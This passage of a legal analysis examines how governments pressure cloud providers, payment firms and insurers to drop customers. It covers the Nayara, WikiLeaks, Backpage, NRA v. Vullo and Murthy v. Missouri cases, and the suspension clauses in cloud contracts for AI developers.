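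Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that a government asked for this cutoff. The pressure came from the press, employees and shareholders, and the government was the customer. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, presented the episode as evidence that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes. Microsoft could cut off some of a military's services during a war and keep the rest of the contract, but only because the ministry had, in the company's words, a "standard commercial relationship" with it and was bound by the same acceptable-use policy as every other customer.

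### Contracts that limit the provider's power

A customer with enough bargaining power can refuse those terms, as Israel's government appears to have done with its main cloud suppliers, Google and Amazon. In 2021 the two companies won a contract known as Nimbus to provide cloud services across the government, including the military. The Guardian reported in October 2025, citing leaked documents, that Nimbus forbids both companies from restricting how the government uses their services, even if that use breaks their standard terms. If that is accurate, neither company could cut off a military unit under Nimbus, as Microsoft did, without breaching the contract.

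AI developers have negotiated protection too, and one of their contracts is public. CoreWeave filed its May 2025 agreement with OpenAI with the US securities regulator, with prices and some periods blacked out. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI reverses the usual rule on suspension. CoreWeave may not suspend service "at any time for any reason" except in a few listed cases:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that "expressly requires" it
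- a "legally binding demand" from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- maintenance that both companies have agreed on
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as war or a natural disaster
- OpenAI's failure to pay undisputed bills after notice and time to cure
- a request from OpenAI itself under the contract's security rules

A phone call from an official fits none of these. Even when a binding order arrives, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it, share what it knows, and keep the suspension as short as possible. If the order comes from a court or law enforcement, CoreWeave must also cooperate with reasonable requests to help OpenAI challenge it. CoreWeave also gave up the right to terminate if OpenAI or its users break the acceptable-use policy or use the service unlawfully. Its only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the cost of resulting third-party claims.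 An official therefore could not persuade CoreWeave to "enforce its contract" by dropping OpenAI over a user's misconduct, whereas Parler's terms left it exposed to that kind of pressure.

If either company terminates the contract, CoreWeave generally has to keep the machines running for a transition period, though the length is redacted in the public copy. The contract also limits damages, but not for "willful misconduct", so a deliberate cutoff in breach of the agreement could cost CoreWeave far more than a year's fees. This gives CoreWeave a reason to refuse an official's informal request and a respectable way to explain the refusal.

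One possible gap is that CoreWeave's terms excuse it from performing because of "government actions or restrictions", and a nervous provider might claim that official pressure counts. But the clause covers only events that are beyond the provider's control and that it cannot reasonably get around. A request that CoreWeave could lawfully decline would be hard to describe that way, though a threat to revoke a permit or cancel a contract would be a closer case.

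Even some very large customers lack such terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave temporarily limit or suspend service in its "sole discretion" to protect its network, for emergency maintenance, or in response to an order, a governmental demand or a law enforcement request "that requires CoreWeave to do so". That wording excludes a purely voluntary request, but a provider could more easily read it to cover an insistent letter than it could the phrase "legally binding demand" in OpenAI's contract. A breach of the acceptable-use policy is also a breach of Meta's contract, and CoreWeave can terminate if Meta doesn't fix a material breach after notice. Meta may have accepted the weaker clause because it owns large data centres and could absorb a suspension more easily than OpenAI.

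These protections bind only the provider, so a government with the legal power to order a cutoff can still do so under either contract. The gain for OpenAI is that an official must put the demand in a form that OpenAI can see and a court can review.

### Nayara Energy

Microsoft's dispute with the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy began with an actual law, though its reach was in doubt. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara because of its ties to Russia. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 percent of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025). Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to the refiner, including employees' Outlook email and Teams. Nayara accounts for about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, as S&P Global reported, and it was already cutting production because shipowners wanted to end their contracts with it.

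According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft had shut it out of its own data even though it held "fully paid-up licences". Nayara said that Microsoft had acted solely on its own interpretation of the European sanctions, and that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and risked penalties there if it wrongly decided that the sanctions didn't apply. A provider will tend to read an unclear law broadly when it could be punished for serving a customer but faces only a small contract claim for dropping it.

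The refiner Nayara arranged temporary email through the Indian company Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction under India's arbitration law, and the court issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Rediff's news site reported that Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services at 10 am that Wednesday, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). Nayara's lawyer confirmed the restoration in court, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

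Nayara withdrew its petition because its services had been restored, Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The judge recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved, allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. He did not decide whether the sanctions required the suspension or whether the contract allowed it, so Nayara overstated the result when it said that the court had decided the case "in favour of Nayara Energy".

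Microsoft did not publicly explain why it restored Nayara's service. The lawsuit may have been the reason, but Microsoft may also have received legal advice that the sanctions did not apply to its Indian business, or the Indian government may have intervened. The timing still suggests that filing quickly was worthwhile. Nayara had its service back two days after the court's notice, while Parler waited ten days for a ruling and lost. But Nayara supplied fuel to a large country and sued in that country's courts, and most customers could not count on either advantage.

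### A suspension notice on a Friday evening

Suppose a small AI developer rents all its computers from AWS on the standard terms. It sells businesses access to a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is also 20 days into training a successor on 512 chips. At 6 pm on a Friday, AWS emails the developer to suspend its whole account for a material breach by one of the developer's users.

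Once the account is suspended, the developer's engineers can no longer send commands to it or reach anything in it. The developer's customers will probably lose access to the model. The developer also loses access to the training run, whether or not the machines keep running. On AWS they may stay on for a while, whereas Google says it shuts down a suspended project's workloads. AWS's agreement makes the developer responsible for any fees AWS bills during a suspension, though AWS may choose to bill them only if it reinstates the account.

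After the cutoff, the developer still owns its model and data but can use only the copies it has kept outside AWS. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about two minutes. A checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume, is larger because it includes the training software's running records. At 14 bytes per parameter, a common figure, it takes up 980 gigabytes and can be copied in about 13 minutes. Copying 50 terabytes of training data would take 11 hours. The developer can easily make these copies on Thursday, but by Friday evening it can't make them without AWS's cooperation.

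If the developer sends a checkpoint to a second provider at 2 am every night, it loses 16 hours of training, or 8,192 chip-hours, which would cost about $25,000 to repeat at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. If it kept every checkpoint in the suspended account, it has to either restart the 20-day run, at a cost of about $740,000, or wait for AWS to restore access. The agreement makes backups the customer's job, so AWS could cite that term against a claim for the difference.

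The developer can restart its service for customers over the weekend if it has a copy of the finished model, an open account with a second provider and enough chips available there. If the chips are a different make, it may need to adapt its software first. An unused second account helps much less, because a new customer may have to wait for approval to rent hundreds of chips. If a third company also sells the model through its own hosted service, that company's customers may notice nothing.

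AWS's agreement requires notice but does not require the notice to give detailed reasons or name anyone who complained. The developer should ask for both. If one user caused the breach, the developer can remove that user, as the agreement requires anyway, and tell AWS that it has remedied the problem. It can also ask AWS to restore everything else, since the agreement allows AWS to suspend "any portion" of a service. AWS has no contractual duty to reply over the weekend. If the developer has not remedied the breach after 30 days, AWS can terminate the agreement, and the developer then has no promised period in which to retrieve its data. Under Microsoft's 2019 terms, it would have 60 days before Microsoft could delete the data.

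The developer's best argument is that AWS did not "reasonably determine" that a material breach had occurred, as the agreement requires. Suppose the developer proves this. If it paid AWS $12 million for the suspended services over the previous year and lost customers worth $20 million, the agreement caps its damages at $12 million. It would probably recover much less, because the exclusions for lost profits and unavailability cover most of the loss, and AWS owes no service credits for a period of suspension.

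The developer could ask a court to order the service restored, but it probably couldn't get an order before Monday, and Parler's experience suggests that it should plan for at least ten days without service. Its chances would be better than Parler's if it could show that the breach was minor or that it had already removed the offending user. If an official had prompted the suspension, the developer might also have a claim against that official, but AWS's agreement would not require AWS to disclose the official's role. AWS promises to notify customers of legal demands for their data, but not of requests to cut off their service.

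## Pressure on intermediaries before Murthy: WikiLeaks, Backpage and the NRA

Amazon removed a politically controversial customer, WikiLeaks, from its cloud a decade before it suspended Parler. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing classified State Department cables from a collection of more than 250,000. Attackers knocked the site offline by flooding its main host with traffic. WikiLeaks then moved to Amazon's servers, which could withstand such attacks, but stayed there for only a few days.

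### Amazon and WikiLeaks

Joe Lieberman, an independent senator from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee. On Tuesday 30 November his committee staff questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. On Wednesday Amazon stopped hosting the site. Lieberman said Amazon had told his staff of the decision that morning, according to PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010). Earlier that week he had called for the federal government to shut WikiLeaks down. He welcomed Amazon's decision and wanted other hosting companies to boycott the site.

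Amazon gave no public explanation until late Thursday, according to *Amazon Responds to WikiLeaks Reports* (Schwartz, 2010). In its statement, reprinted in full in Talking Points Memo's *Amazon*, the company said it was "inaccurate" that a government inquiry had prompted the decision. It also denied that the attacks were the reason, saying it had fended them off. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms of service, including one in which customers affirm that they hold the rights to the content they post. WikiLeaks did not own the cables, and Amazon thought their release could endanger human rights workers.

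On Friday WikiLeaks replied that this account "does not accord with the facts on public record", according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). WikiLeaks does not appear to have sued Amazon or Lieberman, so no court ordered Amazon to hand over its emails or its executives to testify under oath.

Amazon acted within about a day of the inquiry, which suggests that the inquiry mattered. The breach Amazon cited began as soon as WikiLeaks put the cables on its servers, so the breach does not by itself explain why Amazon acted on that Wednesday. But Amazon did not screen customers in advance, and it may have noticed the breach only because of the enormous news coverage. Lieberman's staff may also have alerted Amazon to a breach that it would have acted on anyway. Or Amazon may have worried about what the senator would do next and looked for a term it could cite. Amazon's statement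 is consistent with all three explanations.

To prove that the inquiry caused the cutoff, WikiLeaks would have needed strong evidence from inside Amazon, such as a message showing that managers knew about the cables and were content to host them until the committee called. Without such evidence, a provider with broad terms of service can almost always cite a reason of its own.

Techdirt's *Just Weeks After Cutting Off Wikileaks, Amazon Brags* (2010) noted that Amazon may also have had a business reason to keep officials happy. Later that December, Amazon announced that the US government was one of its biggest cloud customers. If Amazon cut off WikiLeaks to please the government, without any official threatening it, WikiLeaks would have had no government act to challenge.

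Besides proving causation, WikiLeaks would have had to show that Lieberman's staff coerced Amazon. The Supreme Court had first addressed this kind of coercion in a dispute over paperback books.

### Bantam Books and the morality commission

Rhode Island's legislature created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The commission could investigate obscene publications and recommend prosecutions, but it could not prosecute anyone or ban a book. According to the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission wrote to distributors about books and magazines that a majority of its members considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. By January 1960 it had listed more than 100 publications, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*.

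Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor that covered most of the state, received at least 35 notices on official stationery. The notices asked for Silverstein's "cooperation" or thanked him for it in advance. The first said that police chiefs had the list and that "the Attorney General will act for us in case of non-compliance". Another said that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to find out what Silverstein had done in response.

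Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, had his staff collect unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. He testified that he did so to avoid "some sort of a court action". He thus explained why he had complied, whereas Amazon's denial in 2010 left its reason for acting an open question.

Four New York publishers sued. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Supreme Court agreed that he could legally ignore the advice, but wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It held that the commission had run an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship".

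The Court was especially concerned that the commission had bypassed the criminal trial in which the state would have had to prove a book obscene to convict a bookseller. The commission gave publishers no hearing or appeal, and its notices also stopped sales to adults. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

The Court also explained why publishers needed to be able to sue over threats made to distributors. A distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while a publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. The trial court had found that the notices reduced sales, which was enough to show injury to the publishers.

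Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought the commission was entitled to state its views and ask distributors to cooperate, and that "a word to the wise" could fix the overbearing tone of its letters. A distributor or publisher that disagreed could ask a court for a ruling or wait to be prosecuted. That is reasonable for a publisher, but a heavy burden on a wholesaler, who would have to risk prosecution over a few paperbacks.

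The majority still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor informally if they were genuinely trying to help it comply with a valid law and avoid prosecution. The commission failed that test because it had set out to suppress the books.

### Backpage and the sheriff's letter

The next case involved credit card companies, which did not carry the speech. Backpage.com published classified advertisements, including an adult section that Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, associated with sex trafficking. The magazine Reason reported that Dart had failed to get federal legislation against the site. On 29 June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on his official letterhead, demanding that they "immediately cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. He wrote that his letter "compels" them "to sever ties" with the site.

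Visa and MasterCard complied. They stopped processing payments for every ad on the site, including ads unrelated to sex, according to the entry for *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County* in WILMap, Stanford's database of internet cases.

Backpage sued the sheriff in federal court in the Northern District of Illinois (*Backpage.com, LLC v. Sheriff Thomas J. Dart*), and the court issued a temporary restraining order. But on 21 August it refused a preliminary injunction. According to Techdirt, the court accepted that one could read the letter as a threat but did not consider it censorship, because Dart had no legal authority over the card companies.

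Backpage had asked for an unusual remedy, an order making Sheriff Dart notify Visa and MasterCard of any ruling that his demands were probably unlawful. The order would have removed his threat as a reason to refuse Backpage but left the card companies free to choose. Parler, by contrast, later asked a court to force Amazon to take it back.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Backpage on 30 November, as Leonard recounts in *7th Circuit Rules Chicago Sheriff Violated First Amendment Rights of Backpage.com*. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Dart could express his opinion of the site, but that an official violates the First Amendment by trying to shut down an avenue of expression through "actual or threatened imposition of government power or sanction". Courthouse News reported that Posner called the card companies "victims of government coercion".

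Dart had argued that he was only expressing his personal distaste for Backpage. The court rejected this argument and ordered him to stop his campaign, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2016.

The sheriff's lack of authority over Visa and MasterCard was therefore no defense. He was a law enforcement official who had written to them about legal sanctions in language that sounded like an order. A company might reasonably comply without first researching the limits of a county sheriff's powers, especially if the customer brought in little revenue.

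### The NRA and New York's insurance regulator

Maria Vullo, superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services, had much more direct power over the companies she dealt with. She regulated every insurer and bank doing business in the state, and could open investigations, bring civil charges, negotiate large fines and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered insurance as a member benefit. Lockton administered the policies, and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote them. One policy, Carry Guard, covered people who injured or killed someone with a gun, even if the act was intentional and criminal. That coverage was illegal in New York, and the NRA had promoted the policy without the licence it needed.

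The table follows the Supreme Court's account in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), much of which comes from the NRA's complaint. The courts had to assume the complaint was true because Vullo asked them to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Vullo starts investigating Carry Guard, which Lockton and Chubb suspend by mid-November |
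| 14 February 2018 | A gunman kills 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida |
| 25 February | Lockton's chairman privately tells the NRA that Lockton will drop it to avoid losing its New York licence |
| 27 February | Vullo meets senior executives of Lloyd's |
| 19 April | Vullo sends guidance letters to insurers and banks, and issues a press release with Governor Andrew Cuomo |
| 2 and 7 May | Lockton and Chubb settle with Vullo's department for $7 million and $1.3 million |
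| 9 May | Lloyd's tells its underwriters to end all insurance for the NRA |
| 11 May | The NRA sues |
| 20 December | Lloyd's settles for $5 million |

The most damaging allegation concerned Vullo's meeting with Lloyd's. She allegedly raised technical violations in the insurance market, many of which had nothing to do with the NRA, and said she would be "less interested in pursuing" them "so long as Lloyd's ceased providing insurance to gun groups". Other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, offered policies similar to the NRA's. According to the allegation, Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business, and Vullo agreed to limit her enforcement to underwriters that served the NRA.

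Her public statements were milder. In the guidance letters, she "encouraged" companies to review their relationships with the NRA and manage any "reputational risks". In the press release, she urged insurers and banks to join companies that had already dropped the group. In their settlements, Lockton and Chubb promised not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance again, even if it was lawful.

In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled against the NRA. It considered the letters even-handed and the Lloyd's meeting an ordinary negotiation over violations of insurance law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 30 May 2024. It said the appeals court should not have examined each event in isolation, because the private meeting helped show how insurers would have understood the letters.

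To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress its speech. The threat can be implicit, and under the Constitution an offer to overlook violations in exchange for compliance is equivalent to a threat to prosecute. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to act against the illegal insurance policies, but their illegality did not entitle her to use her enforcement powers against the group's advocacy.

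### How courts distinguish coercion from persuasion

Several federal appeals courts had developed a four-factor test from *Bantam Books*. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court endorsed the test as a useful but incomplete guide in which no single factor decides a case.

1. **Wording and tone.** The Rhode Island notices and Dart's letter read like orders, but a polite letter can also be coercive. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), a New York City borough president objected to a church's billboard in a letter to the billboard company. He mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company earned in his borough and told it to contact his legal counsel. The Second Circuit found an implicit threat.
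2. **Regulatory authority.** A company is less likely to ignore an official who has direct power over it. The Supreme Court compared a stern letter from a federal prosecutor in New York with one from an out-of-state school board. But neither the Rhode Island commission nor Dart had the power to punish the companies directly.
3. **Whether the company perceived a threat.** Silverstein testified that he feared a court case. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded the view that Vullo's investigation had turned the gun issue into a "regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter".
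4. **Reference to consequences.** The Second Circuit called this perhaps the most important factor. A federal appeals court in Washington had doubted in *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991) that criticism or embarrassment violates anyone's rights if the government threatens no sanction.

Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that lower courts should not rely too heavily on these factors. He thought that assessing the evidence separately under each factor had contributed to the Second Circuit's mistake. In his view, courts should return to the basic question of whether a reasonable person would see a threat aimed at speech.

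On the public record, WikiLeaks would have had a weak coercion claim under this test. Lieberman chaired a committee that could investigate Amazon and hold hearings, but he could not prosecute or fine the company. He is not known to have mentioned any penalty, and Amazon denied that the inquiry had affected it. A recording of his staff's conversation with Amazon might have strengthened the claim, because staff could have made a threat in private that the senator did not make in public.

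Courts have also disagreed about when pressure goes too far. Lakier (2026) writes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that some courts focused on whether the official intended to suppress speech, while others asked whether the official had applied enough force. The Ninth Circuit took the second approach in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), where it looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party".

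Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the force test ignores how businesses behave. A company may give in to modest pressure because resisting brings it trouble and little benefit. She reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never deliberately use threats or promised favours to suppress protected speech, however small the threat and whether or not it works.

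The opinion supports Lakier best on threats that fail, because it says that officials cannot even "attempt to coerce" private companies for this purpose. It is less clear on trivial threats, because the test still depends on what a reasonable person would perceive, and a court could decide that nobody would take a very small penalty seriously. Lakier acknowledges that the Court did not expressly reject the contrary rulings, so some lower courts may continue to require more forceful threats. The speaker could also lack standing if the intermediary ignores the threat and the speaker loses nothing.

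### Why pressure over insurance can be a speech case

Vullo argued that the First Amendment did not apply because she had regulated only business relationships. She contended that underwriting an insurance policy is not speech and that she had not stopped the NRA from publishing anything.

The Supreme Court answered that Vullo's alleged purpose made it a speech case. The Rhode Island commission had also interfered with a business relationship, between a distributor and its publishers, to suppress books. Dart had targeted Backpage's income, and the justices quoted Posner's comparison of that tactic to killing someone "by cutting off his oxygen supply rather than by shooting him". They reasoned that the NRA likewise needed insurance and financial services to spread its message, and that Vullo knew it.

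Cuomo had been unusually open about the purpose in August 2018, when he used Twitter to urge businesses to cut ties with the NRA in order to put it into "financial jeopardy" and "shut them down".

This approach prevents officials from evading the First Amendment by choosing a less obvious target. An insurance regulator has no general power over an advocacy group but can put pressure on it through its insurers. The insurers usually care less about the group's message than the group does and are less willing to anger their regulator. If the official makes the threat in a private meeting, voters cannot hold the official responsible.

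The rule applies only if the plaintiff shows that the official meant to punish or suppress speech. A regulator who stops an insurer from selling illegal policies also puts pressure on a business relationship, and may badly damage an advocacy group, but does not violate the First Amendment if the group's views were not a reason for the action.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in her own opinion that enforcing the law often involves coercion, so proof of coercion does not by itself show that the government has violated anyone's right to speak. She found the comparison with *Bantam Books* awkward because the NRA's insurance did not carry the group's message the way a book or billboard would. She thought the law on retaliation might suit the case better.

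In a typical retaliation case, the plaintiff first shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for the official's action. The official can then defeat the claim by proving that she would have done the same thing anyway. Vullo could have made a good argument of this kind about Carry Guard, since the policy was illegal. She would have had more trouble explaining why she wanted Lloyd's to drop other gun groups, since nothing indicated that those groups had illegal policies.

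### Qualified immunity on remand

The Supreme Court had decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation. It left the Second Circuit free to reconsider whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established when they acted. For a right to be clearly established, earlier decisions must have gone beyond a general principle and made it clear to any reasonable official that the particular conduct was unlawful.

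On 17 July 2025 the Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025) granted her immunity. The court sorted the earlier cases by whom the officials had pressured:

- In *Zieper v. Metzinger* (2007), police and FBI agents pressed a filmmaker to remove his own film from the internet. They had put pressure on the speaker.
- In *Bantam Books* and *Okwedy*, officials pressed a distributor and a billboard company, which were conduits for someone else's speech.
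- Vullo allegedly pressed insurers, which did business with the NRA but did not carry its speech.

The court found that no controlling decision before 2024 had applied the rule where neither the company nor the activity was connected with expression. A reasonable official in 2017 or 2018 might therefore have believed that Vullo's conduct was lawful, particularly since the insurance policies were illegal. The judges added that it would make "little sense" to expect an official to know better when their own court had got the question wrong in 2022. They granted immunity on the retaliation claim for similar reasons, because officials in the earlier cases had punished the speaker directly.

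*Backpage* was the hardest precedent for the Second Circuit to distinguish, since Visa and MasterCard were not publishers either. The court called it "a closer call" but said Dart had interfered with speech more directly, by stopping customers from buying ads. Loss of insurance would have hurt the NRA's advocacy only indirectly and over time. The difference is real, but the Supreme Court had treated the two cases as closely analogous and said it was breaking no new ground.

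The two rulings are compatible because immunity depends on how specifically earlier cases had addressed the official's conduct. An old principle can cover a new kind of pressure even if earlier cases hadn't made that clear to officials. But this gives officials an advantage if they find a less familiar way to apply pressure. The Second Circuit denied that it was letting officials violate rights whenever they could find a "sufficiently novel" method, although its decision does protect the first official to use one.

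In October 2025, the NRA asked the Supreme Court to review the immunity ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, it argued that the law was already clear and that a violation can be obvious even if no earlier case has quite the same facts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Urges Supreme Court to Pare Back Qualified Immunity* argued that immunity is rarely appropriate in slow-moving First Amendment disputes, since officials have time to find out what the law requires. That argument has some force here because Vullo ran a department that enforced the law and dealt with the insurers for months, while a police officer may have only seconds to make a decision.

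The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 February 2026, leaving the Second Circuit's immunity ruling in place (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*). The refusal did not endorse the Second Circuit's reasoning.

### What remains of damages

The NRA won a unanimous Supreme Court decision but received no damages. The trial court had already dismissed its claims against Cuomo and the department under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents people from suing a state in federal court. Once Vullo had immunity, the Second Circuit told the trial court to dismiss the remaining claims, so no court decided whether she had said what the NRA alleged.

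A future plaintiff with a similar case should have a better chance. An official who repeats Vullo's alleged conduct today cannot easily claim that the law was unclear, because the Supreme Court settled the point on 30 May 2024. Older cases already covered pressure on a conduit for speech. An official could still seek immunity by arguing that those cases don't cover a new kind of intermediary or a vaguer form of pressure.

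Plaintiffs may not recover damages even when officials pressure a familiar type of intermediary. In *Zieper*, the Second Circuit thought a jury could find that the officers had coerced the filmmaker, but granted them immunity because their statements were much less threatening than the notices in *Bantam Books*. In *Doyle v. James* (2025), the same court set aside a ruling that had denied New York's attorney general immunity on a First Amendment claim, and told the trial court to reconsider.

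Damages are harder still to win from federal officials. Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute used to seek damages for constitutional violations, covers state and local officials such as Vullo and Dart, but not normally federal officials acting under federal law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff seek damages from a federal border agent for First Amendment retaliation without a statute that authorised the claim. A company that loses its cloud provider because of a federal official's threat may therefore have no one to collect damages from, even if the threat was plainly unconstitutional.

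Qualified immunity does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop. Backpage won its appeal about five months after Dart wrote his letter, without having to show that earlier cases had clearly prohibited what he did. An injunction is usually more useful than damages to a customer whose intermediary is still under pressure. It helps much less if the customer has already gone out of business, or if the provider will not take the customer back after the threat ends.

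## Murthy v. Missouri and the difficulty of proving who caused a removal

The NRA had sued one regulator over her dealings with a few insurers. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided less than a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over years of contact with several platforms. The plaintiffs had far more evidence than the NRA, including officials' emails, but they lost because they could not show that this contact had led platforms to restrict their posts or was likely to do so in the future.

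### Who contacted which platforms

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five individuals joined them that August: Jill Hines, a healthcare activist; Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit; and the doctors Jayanta Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty, who had questioned COVID-19 lockdowns and mandates. All five said that platforms had removed their posts or shown them to fewer people. They sued the officials they held responsible, but not the platforms. The table follows the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

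| Officials | Platforms | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Mainly Facebook, also Twitter and YouTube | Questioned policies on vaccine misinformation, pushed for removals and suggested new rules, mostly in 2021 |
| Surgeon General | Platforms in general | Issued an advisory in July 2021 urging new algorithms and clear penalties for repeat offenders |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Facebook, later Twitter and YouTube | Reported trends in COVID-19 misinformation, flagged example posts and checked claims at the platforms' request |
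| FBI | Several | Flagged false voting information and foreign influence campaigns, and warned of a possible Russian hack and leak |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Several | Forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, usually adding that it would not reward or punish the platform's decision |

After allowing extensive discovery, Judge Terry Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction in *Missouri v. Biden* on 4 July 2023. He barred the officials from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech, so the ban covered polite requests as well as threats. His order named 21 services, including the Chinese platforms WeChat and Sina Weibo, and added "like companies".

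The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, narrowed the injunction to conduct that would "coerce or significantly encourage" removals. It defined significant encouragement as active, meaningful control over a platform's decision. It thought the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably done both, while the CDC and CISA had probably significantly encouraged removals without coercing them. It still extended the injunction to every platform and every topic, because it believed the officials had harmed all social media users.

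On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that no plaintiff had standing to seek an injunction against any defendant. The Court did not define coercion or approve of what the officials had done. Barrett added in a footnote that the justices expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test.

### Matching the official, the platform and the topic

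Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about the officials' future conduct, Barrett required them to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of at least one official. Past removals counted only as evidence of what was likely to happen next. If the plaintiffs had sought damages, she wrote, tracing the past removals to the officials would have been "the whole ball game".

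The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that because officials had run a pressure campaign and platforms had suppressed certain views, the campaign was probably at least partly responsible for the platforms' decisions. Barrett instead required proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on that topic.

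Most of the plaintiffs failed because the removals they complained about could not be matched to the government contacts they cited. Kulldorff complained about Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on messages between the White House and Facebook, and the record showed no White House contact with LinkedIn. The states cited a Louisiana legislator's Facebook post about children and the vaccine but never said when Facebook acted on it, so it was impossible to tell whether that was before or after the CDC had influenced Facebook's policy. Hoft blamed an FBI warning about hacked material for the removal of a tweet, but his brother had posted the tweet, and Twitter had removed it under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent.

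Even a plaintiff with a good match had to account for the platforms' own reasons for acting. Facebook had removed false health claims since 2018, and it announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House officials in the case began contacting it. Platforms also told the White House several times that posts it had flagged broke no rules. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation decisions, but neither lower court had identified which ones.

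Barrett also thought that many of Doughty's findings were clearly wrong. For example, Doughty had found that Twitter created a streamlined process for the White House's "censorship requests". But the emails he cited were about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had simply told an official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

### Jill Hines and Facebook

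Hines had the strongest evidence. She was co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana, a group that opposed mask and vaccine mandates, and Facebook had repeatedly restricted her and her group. She attributed some of these restrictions to the White House and others to the CDC.

| Facebook's action | Earlier contact Hines cited | Weakness in the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checks on posts about vaccines in pregnancy and reported side effects, from October 2020 | CDC flagged both topics in March 2021 | Hines gave no dates for the individual fact checks |
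| Deletion of one of her groups, July 2021 | White House suggested in April 2021 that Facebook stop recommending such groups | Facebook said it had already stopped recommending health groups, and nobody had discussed deleting them |
| Restriction for an article on heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, May 2022 | CDC warned about unsubstantiated side effects about a year earlier | The CDC had not listed heart inflammation |
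| Warning for reposting Robert F. Kennedy Jr., April 2023 | White House pushed in 2021 for the removal of 12 accounts, including Kennedy's | The White House had not asked Facebook to act against people who reposted them |
| Violations for two posts about children and vaccines, April 2023 | CDC helped Facebook update its rules in November 2021 | The posts may not have broken those rules |

Facebook began limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020, before its contacts with the White House and most of its contacts with the CDC. Justice Barrett still thought one or two of the connections Hines drew between the restrictions and officials might be valid, and was willing to assume that Hines had just enough evidence to trace a past restriction to an official.

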